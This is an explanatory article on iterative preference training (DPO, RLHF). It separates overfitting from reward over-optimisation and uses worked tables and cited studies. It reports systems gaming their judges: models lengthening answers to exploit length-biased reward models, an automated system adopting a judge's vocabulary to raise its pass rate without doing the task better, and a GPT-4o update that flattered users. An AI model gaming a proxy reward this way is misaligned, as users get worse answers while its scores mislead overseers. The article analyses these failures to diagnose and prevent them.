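# Overfitting and over-optimisation in iterative preference training, and why prompts are often changed between rounds

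## How iterative preference training works

Iterative preference training is a way of improving a language model in repeated rounds. In each round, the model answers a set of prompts, a judge ranks the answers, and an algorithm trains the model to make the higher-ranked answers more likely. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round. The judge may be a person, another language model, or a reward model, which learns from past preferences to score answers numerically. Developers use the method late in building an assistant, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and has trained on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning).

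Meta used six rounds of preference training for its Llama 3 models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and smaller projects often run two or three. More rounds do not always help. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) found that quality peaked after the second round and fell after the third. Many developers use new prompts in each round, but whether this protects against the decline depends on its cause.

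### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A prompt is the text the model has to answer, such as a question, an instruction or the conversation so far. For a prompt x, the model assigns every possible answer y a probability, π(y|x). Researchers call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The training data are preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, and the labeller (the person or system that ranks the answers) marks the better one.

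For example, a model might give four answers to the prompt "Why is the sea salty? Explain it to a ten-year-old." Answer A explains that rivers wash a little salt out of rocks and that the salt stays behind when seawater evaporates. Answer B gives the same facts in technical vocabulary, answer C mentions the rivers but not evaporation, and answer D says the salt comes from fish. A reward model scores them 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0.

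The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, turns such scores into preferences. It assumes that each answer has a reward r(x, y) and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Answer A leads D by 3 points, so a labeller who follows the model picks A over D about 95% of the time. A leads B by 1 point, so the labeller picks A over B about 73% of the time. Adding the same constant to all four scores changes none of these probabilities. The model cannot represent a labeller who usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that such cycles are common when answers involve trade-offs between several qualities or when annotators disagree.

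### From the objective to DPO

If training simply maximised the score, the policy would pile its probability onto whatever the reward model happened to rate highest, mistakes included. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

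The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two distributions match and increases as they diverge. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and β sets the penalty per nat.

The older route to this objective, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a reward model and then runs a reinforcement learning algorithm against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, now usually called DPO. It starts from the fact that the objective has an exact solution:

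$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. The objective for one prompt equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*), and only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the optimum.

The table works this out for the salty-sea prompt, on the pretence that A to D are the only answers the model can give.

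| Answer | Score | Reference model | Optimum, β = 5 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 10% | 13% | 31% | over 99.9% |
| B | 1.0 | 40% | 43% | 45% | under 0.1% |
| C | 0.5 | 30% | 29% | 21% | under 0.1% |
| D | −1.0 | 20% | 14% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| Average score | | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| KL from reference, in nats | | 0 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 2.30 |

With a large β the policy barely moves. With a small one it puts nearly everything on the top-scoring answer, which is fine if the score is right. What counts as small depends on the scale of the rewards. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. (Notation varies: Chen and colleagues write β for the inverse quantity, so that in their formulas a large β means a weak penalty.)

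The next step is to solve the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

A policy's departure from its reference model thus encodes a reward, called the implicit reward, which is the first term on the right. In the β = 1 column, it is 1.13 for A and −1.87 for D. Both are 0.87 below the original scores because log Z(x) is 0.87, but the gap between them is still exactly 3.

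The gap is all that the Bradley-Terry model needs. Put the expression for r into it and Z(x), which nobody can compute for a real language model, cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, where π_θ is the model in training, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the other one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

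Minimising the loss takes ordinary gradient descent on a file of preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with a larger weight the worse the implicit reward currently ranks the pair. For A against D, the weight is 0.5 at the start, when policy and reference are identical, and about 0.05 once the preferred answer's implicit reward is higher by 3. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

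The weight shrinks but never reaches zero, so if the labeller always puts A above D, widening the gap always lowers the loss a little further. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows this formally with a framework that trains the implicit reward gap towards a target, in which DPO is the case where the target is infinite.

### Why training goes in rounds

DPO in its original form is offline, meaning that the preference pairs are fixed before training starts, but the model changes as it trains. In the β = 1 column the model now gives answer D only 3% of the time, so it can learn little more from a pair that warns against D, and the answers it has begun to give may not appear in any pair. Pairs built from the current model's answers are on-policy, and those from an earlier version are stale. The shift can be very large. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and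 colleagues, 2024) cites an RLHF run at the AI company Anthropic in which the average ratio of the trained policy's probability for an answer to the starting model's exceeded e²⁵, about 70 billion.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) gave early evidence for training in rounds. The researchers' reward models were less reliable at high scores, and they suspected a shortage of comparisons between good answers. They had crowdworkers compare answers from their best current policy, mixed the new comparisons with the old, trained new reward models and policies, and repeated the process. To test this approach, they compared two 52-billion-parameter runs on datasets of equal size. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the original collection. The other used roughly 15,000 from that collection, 15,000 built by picking high-scoring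 answers, and 15,000 from the iterated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixed data. However, each run also drew its training prompts from its own comparisons, so the runs differed in prompts as well as answers, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

Meta did something similar a year later, as *Llama 2* (2023) describes. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two answers to it, and Meta received the comparisons in weekly batches. Before each tuning round, it collected new comparisons using the latest model, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it trained on. The new answers again came with new prompts.

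More recent comparisons also favour training in rounds. Dong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with iterative DPO and reached a 31.3% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatically judged benchmark, compared with 22.5% for one-shot DPO. Sun and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model with a method closely related to DPO and found steady gains over three rounds. The same reward model ranked their training answers and graded the results, so the experiment shows that training in rounds is good at raising a given reward model's scores, but not whether those scores are accurate.

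### One round, step by step

The recipe of Dong and colleagues is typical and unusually well documented.

1. Choose the prompts. They took 20,000 per round, a different third of a 60,000-prompt pool each time.
2. Sample several answers to each. They drew 16, half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7 (temperature controls how random the sampling is).
3. Rank the answers. A reward model, which they had trained on public preference datasets, scored all 16.
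4. Pair the best with the worst and discard the rest.
5. Train. They added the new pairs to those from earlier rounds and ran DPO over the whole collection for two passes, with a penalty coefficient of 0.1.

With four answers to the salty-sea prompt instead of 16, the round produces one pair, A over D. It drops answers B and C, so the model learns nothing from how a labeller would have compared them. Dong and colleagues paired the best and worst answers because, in their theory, a comparison gives the most information when the two answers differ as much as possible.

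### The choices each round must make

Recipes called iterative DPO make different choices at each of the steps above, including which prompts to use. Fu and Xue had each round's model answer the prompts in the same 12,000-example training set, while Dong and colleagues moved on to prompts the model had not yet trained on.

The labeller can be a group of people, as at Meta, but few open-source projects can afford that, and Dong and colleagues used their reward model instead. Anthropic and Meta retrained their reward models on new comparisons between rounds. Dong and colleagues kept theirs fixed, so any systematic mistake in its scoring recurred in every round.

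The reference model can stay fixed or change between rounds. Dong and colleagues measured drift from the original fine-tuned model throughout. Fu and Xue describe the more standard set-up, in which the policy from one round becomes the reference for the next, and *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses it in a plain two-round example. With a fixed reference, a β of 5 and unchanging scores, the optimum for answer A stays at 13% however many rounds are run. If the reference moves each time, the exponents add up, so five rounds at β = 5 give the same result as one round at β = 1, with A at 31%, and fifty rounds give the result in the β = 0.1 column. Real training only approximates this arithmetic, but it shows that a moving reference weakens the penalty a little more with every round.

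The starting checkpoint is chosen separately from the reference model, although the two are often the same. Anthropic trained a new model in each iteration. Dong and colleagues continued from the last round's model while keeping the original as the reference, which halved their training time with no loss of quality that they could see. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) compares continuing from the previous model with going back to the original each time, and sets the reference to the starting model in both cases.

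The last decision is what to do with data from earlier rounds. Dong and colleagues kept every pair. For Llama 3, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO. The third version of Llama 2 learned only from the second version's answers and got worse at writing rhyming poems, so later versions brought back top-scoring answers from all the earlier rounds.

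Chen and colleagues represent two of these decisions with parameters between 0 and 1, one for how closely the reference model follows the current model and one for how much of the data is on-policy. Increasing either parameter gives the current model more influence over the next round of training.

### Offline, iterative and fully online training

Offline DPO trains on a single fixed dataset and is still in use. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as the stage after supervised fine-tuning for newly released models. Iterative DPO replaces the dataset a few times during training, and between replacements the answers gradually become less like what the current model would write. Step-by-step online DPO avoids this by sampling new answers from the current model at every training step. Reinforcement learning with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) or GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization)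 also samples answers during training, but it learns from the numerical scores of an explicit reward function instead of from ranked pairs.

According to Hu (2024), iterative DPO typically runs for 3 to 10 rounds of 10,000 to 20,000 samples each, compared with 50 to 100 policy updates for PPO, and is popular largely because it is convenient to engineer. Sampling and training happen in separate phases, so the models don't all have to be in GPU memory at once. The loss in quality may be modest. After one round with the 70-billion-parameter model, Sun and colleagues' online training beat the starting model on 85.5% of test prompts, while the offline version beat it on 81.0%, and the gap narrowed in later rounds.

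## Overfitting and over-optimisation are different failures

A model that gets worse after two or three rounds of preference training may have been overfitted or over-optimised. An overfitted model improves on its training examples but not on new prompts, even when the same judge scores both. An over-optimised model also gets higher scores from the judge on new prompts, but its answers stall or get worse by the standard the judge is meant to approximate. Changing the prompts between rounds is a natural defence against overfitting, but it is much less clear whether it reduces over-optimisation.

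### The two definitions

The proxy reward is the score that training increases, such as the output of a reward model. The gold reward is the quality that the proxy is meant to measure. For a chat assistant, this is roughly what users would think of its answers after reading them carefully. Nobody can collect those judgements for every answer, so experimenters approximate the gold reward with human ratings or, in simulations, with a much larger reward model.

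Suppose a developer pauses training, samples new answers from the model, and averages both rewards over two groups of prompts: those the model trained on and those it has never seen. Write P for the proxy averages, G for the gold averages and Δ for the change since training began. Then

$$\text{overfitting gap} = \Delta P_{\text{train}} - \Delta P_{\text{new}}, \qquad \text{over-optimisation gap} = \Delta P_{\text{new}} - \Delta G_{\text{new}}$$

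Overfitting is the gap between how much a score improves on the training prompts and how much it improves on new prompts. Over-optimisation is the gap, on those new prompts, between the improvement in that score and the improvement users get. The two gaps add up to ΔP_train − ΔG_new, the improvement in the training log minus the improvement users get.

The definitions use changes because raw differences can mislead. New prompts may be harder than the training prompts, and a reward model may score every answer too generously. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, considers a proxy that equals the gold reward plus a constant. It gives every answer the wrong value but ranks them all correctly, so optimising it does no harm. For this reason, Wahi suggests subtracting the starting model's gap. But if the starting model already had a habit that the judge overrates, subtracting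 its gap hides the problem.

Over-optimisation can occur without a fall in the gold reward. Wahi describes an automated system that revised its own prompt and raised its pass rate with a judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. Its precision at the actual task, finding defects, stayed the same.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes the same distinction. In overfitting, accuracy on the same task rises on the training data and falls on held-out data. In over-optimisation, the model does get better at earning the proxy reward, but "the metric itself was never quite right". Lambert's lecture based on the book, *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, adds that in over-optimisation the proxy reward also rises on the validation set, and classes the failure as a problem of measurement rather than generalisation. Lambert's examples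 are wordy, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and strings of rare tokens (words or word fragments) that happen to trigger a high score.

### Telling them apart

The proxy and gold rewards can only be compared on a common scale. Win rate against the starting model is convenient because the starting model scores 50% against itself under any judge. With two kinds of prompt and two kinds of score, each run has four win rates. Each row below lists these four for one run, using invented numbers, followed by the two gaps.

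| Run | Proxy, training prompts | Proxy, new prompts | Gold, training prompts | Gold, new prompts | Overfitting gap | Over-optimisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 70% | 68% | 66% | 65% | 2 | 3 |
| Overfitted | 85% | 54% | 79% | 52% | 31 | 2 |
| Over-optimised | 85% | 83% | 45% | 44% | 2 | 39 |
| Both | 92% | 70% | 47% | 42% | 22 | 28 |

The training log shows 85% for both the overfitted run and the over-optimised one. Scoring answers to new prompts with the same reward model separates them, at 54% and 83% respectively, but makes the over-optimised run look successful. Scoring those answers with the gold measure alone shows that all three bad runs performed poorly, but not why. The overfitted model did learn to answer the training prompts well, since careful judges like those answers 79% of the time, but this didn't carry over to new prompts.

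*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time. Noisy judging pulls win rates towards 50%, so a modest gap can appear without any exploitation. A proxy score that rises while the gold score falls is much better evidence of exploitation.

Results from real runs rarely show so clearly which failures occurred. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning run in which the rewards came from rubrics, lists of criteria for grading an answer. Over the last 200 steps, the reward on the training prompts averaged 98%. On a medical benchmark outside the training domain, the proxy score climbed to 72%, while the gold score peaked at 31.2% and then declined. The gap between the two scores was already 29 points at that peak and grew to 44, so 15 points of it opened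 up during training that made the model worse. The difference between 98% and 72% might be due to overfitting, or the benchmark might just be harder. Telling which would require the starting model's scores on both sets of prompts.

### Loose usage

Many researchers use "overfitting" for both failures. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write that models "overfit to the reward function". But they test for over-optimisation, by comparing the proxy and gold rewards on 2,000 instructions that the policy never trained on. *AutoRule* (2025) repeats an earlier finding that reward models may overfit to superficial features such as length. But if the labellers preferred longer answers, a reward model that also prefers them has learned its data correctly, and the problem is in the labels.

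Lambert is not always consistent either. One slide in the lecture describes chat benchmarks as easy to "overfit", though the problem is that judges overrate chatty answers. The later *Regularization* chapter in Manning's edition of the book describes over-optimisation as a drop in performance on inputs unlike the training data, which sounds more like overfitting.

The loose usage matters most when it justifies a design choice. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, split about 60,000 prompts into three portions and used one per round, "to avoid overfitting during the fine-tuning". They didn't run an experiment to show which failure they were avoiding. They also chose their training settings by win rate on held-out prompts, with the same small reward model, PairRM, that ranked the training answers. That check would reject the overfitted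 run in the table and might well choose the over-optimised one. (They did report independent benchmarks afterwards.)

### Cases that test the definitions

Suppose "Why is the sea salty?" is in the prompt set for every round, and by the fourth round the model always answers it with the same paragraph. This apparent memorisation is not necessarily overfitting, because with a small β, a model can arrive at a single stock answer just by solving the training objective. The model has overfitted if its answers to other prompts, such as questions about tides and rain, have not improved as well. The damage is worse if it also recites the paragraph about rivers and evaporation to someone asking how to desalinate water.

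The stock answer might also be D, the one about fish, because the reward model badly misjudges that one prompt. The proxy and gold scores then diverge on the training prompt, while nothing changes elsewhere. Because this exploit depends on a particular prompt, replacing the prompts could help with the reward model's errors as well as with memorisation. Neither gap measures lost variety, which also matters because the next round needs two different answers to make a preference pair.

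A reward model can itself overfit. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, treat this as a separate problem from over-optimisation: a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons can start rising after a single pass through its training data. They connect the two problems with an example of three possible answers, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first answer with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first answer beats the third 73% of the time, so there is a 27% chance that the single comparison favours the third. If it does, fitting the data as closely as possible gives the third answer an infinite advantage over the first, and a policy with no KL penalty ends up choosing the third answer, which has a true reward of 0. In the other 73% of cases, the estimated advantage is also infinite, but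 it favours the first answer, so the policy ends up choosing the best one.

Here the reward model overfitted and the policy over-optimised, so it helps to say which model a diagnosis is about. The table can be confusing in this situation. Suppose a reward model is accurate on the prompts in its own training data and unreliable elsewhere, and a policy trains on those same prompts. The policy might score 80% by the proxy on both the training prompts and new ones, but 72% on the training prompts and 45% on new ones by the gold measure. The policy generalised well, since its proxy score is the same on both, but the reward model did not. The gold scores alone would wrongly suggest that the policy overfitted. Wolf and colleagues reduced the risk of this mix-up by training their reward models on one split of the prompts and the policy on another.

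Anthropic looked for this kind of error by splitting its preference data in half and training a separate 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. It then optimised a policy against one model and scored it with both. According to Lambert's book, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 training samples. The comparison reveals errors caused by chance features of one half of the data, but it probably understates over-optimisation because it misses errors that both halves share, such as a preference for long answers among the annotators.

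A reward model that fits its data well can still be over-optimised. A statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), treats fit and over-optimisation as separate questions, because optimisation moves the policy away from the answers used to check the fit.

The last case is a model that writes longer and longer answers, which its reward model scores highly on every prompt. The proxy reward rises on both training and new prompts while the gold reward stalls, so this is over-optimisation, and changing the prompts would not fix it. But this diagnosis requires a gold measure that doesn't also overrate long answers. If the gold measure has the same bias, every score rises and the run appears to be going well.

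### The Snorkel leaderboard episode

A public example came in January 2024, when a 7-billion-parameter model from the data company Snorkel AI ranked second on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard for instruction following. It was behind GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge and the baseline for every comparison. Snorkel had trained the model with three rounds of iterative DPO, using different prompts in each round and PairRM to label the preferences. The model won 30.2% of its comparisons, and 34.9% when it wrote 16 answers to each prompt and PairRM chose one.

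AlpacaEval's 805 instructions came from a different source than the training prompts, so overfitting is a poor explanation for the score. In its model card, Snorkel AI warned of another explanation, that the judge was biased towards longer responses and the reward model might be too. By April, the company was saying in *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we're not there anymore)* (2024) that both favoured length, that this had encouraged the model to write longer answers, and that it had asked the benchmark's maintainers to adjust for length.

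The size of the bias is easy to demonstrate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the baseline GPT-4 model to be as concise as possible, and its win rate fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they asked it for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts on a model's answers:

$$P(\text{win on prompt } x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\ell_x}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

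In this formula, θ is the model's general strength, Δℓ_x is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and γ_x is how hard the prompt is for the baseline. The tanh makes a huge difference in length count for little more than a moderate one. Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero and average over the prompts to estimate how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. With the correction, GPT-4's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions. The correction also raised the leaderboard's rank correlation with rankings from human votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

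After the correction for answer length, Snorkel's score fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and the model dropped eight places. The 4.9-point drop understates how much of its progress came from longer answers, because the correction also raised the score of the model Snorkel had started from. Figures from Wu and colleagues, which leave out the 16-answer selection, show that the three rounds raised the score by 15.5 points before the correction (from 14.7% to 30.2%) and by 9.3 points after it (from 17.1% to 26.4%). Over those rounds, the model's answers became 63% longer on average. About 40% of the apparent improvement therefore disappeared, and the rest remained after this particular correction.

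Wu and colleagues give a clearer example from a model they trained with IPO, a relative of DPO with a different loss. Between the first and second rounds, its answers grew 57% longer and its uncorrected win rate rose from 20.8% to 23.4%, but its corrected win rate fell from 23.8% to 21.1%. A developer using only the uncorrected benchmark would have continued training.

Length correction deals only with length, and a developer could optimise against the corrected score too, since any gold measure becomes another proxy once someone starts training on it. Dubois and colleagues tried this by cutting GPT-4's weaker answers down to a few characters. Without a safeguard, this raised the corrected win rate to 25.9%, compared with 3.7% on the uncorrected metric. With the safeguard they adopted, the corrected win rate still reached 12.2%.

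The same problem occurred on a larger scale in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed almost anything they wrote, then withdrew it within days. According to Lambert's lecture, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the older ones. Offline benchmarks looked good and users in A/B tests preferred the update. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but no evaluation tracked sycophancy, so the measurements used in place of the gold reward did not capture the problem.

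### What each diagnosis predicts about the remedy

An overfitted model needs more prompts and more varied ones, or fewer passes over the same pairs. Better labels on the old prompts would help little. The overfitted run in the table already wins 79% of the time on its training prompts by the gold measure, so its labels were good enough.

If training has over-optimised the model, the remedy is better labels or less optimisation. More prompts judged by the same labeller should do little, since the model already applies what it learned to prompts it has never seen. They may even reinforce the exploit. The exception is an exploit that works only on particular prompts, like the fish answer.

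Coste and colleagues' simulations fit the second prediction. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained much smaller proxies on its labels, some of which they flipped at random to imitate human disagreement. Then they optimised policies against five proxies at once, using either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With reinforcement learning, this prevented over-optimisation when they added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, without any change to the prompts. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. However, the flipped labels were random mistakes, which tend to affect each reward model differently. Five reward models trained on labels from annotators who all like long answers would agree with one another, so taking the lowest score would not help much.

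Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of preference training with a 410-million-parameter policy, collecting comparisons on 1,000 prompts in each round and training a new reward model every time. Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked clearly better than using only the newest batch or a mixed sample of the same size. When they used a sample, excluding repeated prompts helped only modestly. These results are roughly what one would expect if the reward model's errors are the main problem and more labels reduce them. But the repeated prompts were in the reward model's training data, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the policy trains on the same prompts again.

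Optimising less, with a stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop, should shrink both gaps, because a model that has changed little has had little chance to memorise answers or exploit a judge. An improvement from either measure therefore doesn't show which failure was present. It would be more informative to change only the prompts or only the labeller.

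## Over-optimisation within a single round

A model can get worse in its first round of preference training, before it has seen any preference pair twice. A judge is most reliable on answers like the ones it learned from, and training changes which answers the model gives. If the judge badly overrates an answer that the starting model almost never writes, the error has little effect at first but a large one once training makes that answer common.

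### How optimisation finds a judge's errors

Suppose the model in the salty-sea example can also give a fifth answer, E, a 2,000-word essay that repeats itself and gets several facts wrong. The starting model writes E once in a thousand attempts, so the reward model probably never saw anything like it. The reward model has learned that longer answers tend to be better, and it gives E a score of 4. The gold score is −2. For answers A to D, the two scores agree exactly. Solving the usual objective with different KL penalties gives these results:

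| KL penalty β | Share of answer E | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward | KL from reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 2.2% | 1.21 | 1.07 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 2.14 | 0.68 | 1.78 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 4.00 | −2.00 | 6.91 |

On the starting model's answers, the average proxy and gold rewards differ by only 0.006, so a routine check of the reward model would find nothing wrong. Moderate optimisation then helps, because the model shifts from answer D to A. But the objective multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant. At β = 0.5, that factor is about 55 for A and 2,981 for E, which raises E's probability from one in a thousand to one in four. The proxy reward rises throughout the table, while the gold reward peaks and then falls sharply.

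The direction of the error matters because optimisation shifts the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. If the reward model had underrated E by the same amount, the policy would have written E even less often and nobody would have noticed.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Tracing the gold reward through training takes a huge number of human judgements, and the cost had been an obstacle. The OpenAI researchers therefore replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million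 and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

They optimised using reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and using best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, but it does change the distribution of answers. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is log n − (n−1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

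With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues measured the distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted one curve to each method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants α and β are fitted to the data, and they differ between the two methods and between proxies. This β describes how quickly the gains diminish and is different from the β in the DPO loss, which the developer chooses in advance.

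To find the peak of the reinforcement learning curve, differentiate it:

$$\frac{dR_{\text{RL}}}{dd} = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.3, the gain peaks at about 3.1 standard deviations when d ≈ 10.3, a KL divergence of about 106 nats. It returns to zero at d = exp(α/β) ≈ 28, and beyond that the policy is worse than it was before training. The location of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so small changes in β move it a long way. It is at about 400 nats when β is 0.25 and about 7 nats when β is 0.5.

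Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, not from theory. But the best-of-n curve, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they doubt that it holds for very small changes.

KL distances are not comparable between reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Reinforcement learning used far more KL for the same improvement, partly because a policy can drift in ways that affect neither the gold nor the proxy reward. The two methods looked much more alike in plots of gold reward against proxy reward.

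### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were less prone to over-optimisation. With 90,000 comparisons, α for reinforcement learning stayed almost constant across reward-model sizes while β fell steadily as the models grew, which makes the peak later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

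Repeating the data did not overcome the threshold. After one pass over 2,000 comparisons, the validation loss was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but the gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost identical. Adding a KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve without raising the peak gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, but it fits the simulations by Coste and colleagues, in which a penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation of a single reward model also reduced performance.

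Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. In their theoretical model, gold rewards are random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats cannot exceed

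$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. The intuition is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of m random draws is only about σ√(2 log m) above average. Data therefore has steeply diminishing returns, and the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

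They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold reward closely followed √(log M) as M rose from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase that raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, so they never trained a policy. They added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the benefit might have come from more comparisons or from more varied prompts.

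### Why the gold reward falls

Random noise in the proxy cannot explain a fall in gold reward. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Part of a high-scoring answer's proxy lead over the average is then luck, and its expected gold lead is the proxy lead multiplied by Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)). If the two variances are equal, the expected gold lead is half the proxy lead. More noise shrinks the gain, but expected gold reward still rises with the proxy score.

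For the gold reward to fall, the errors have to get worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers past the point where this improves them. They attribute most of β to errors like this, and read α as partly reflecting noise. Their experiments don't separate the two effects, so this is an interpretation of the fits.

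How the gold reward changes with optimisation depends on the conditions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of inference-time methods, in which the gold reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

The averages also hide a lot of variation between prompts. One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, although most people would prefer the sponge. The gold model is itself a reward model, and the experiment doesn't measure any gap between its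 scores and what people want.

### DPO without a separate reward model

Although DPO trains directly on preference pairs, the resulting policy encodes an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), which can serve as a proxy. By this measure, the policy always scores higher than the model it started from. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the implicit reward is β KL(π‖π_ref), which is positive once the policy has moved. Averaged over the starting model's answers, it is −β KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative. This holds on new prompts as well as training prompts, whether or not the policy has improved. A rising KL divergence therefore corresponds to a rising proxy reward, except that this proxy changes as the policy trains.

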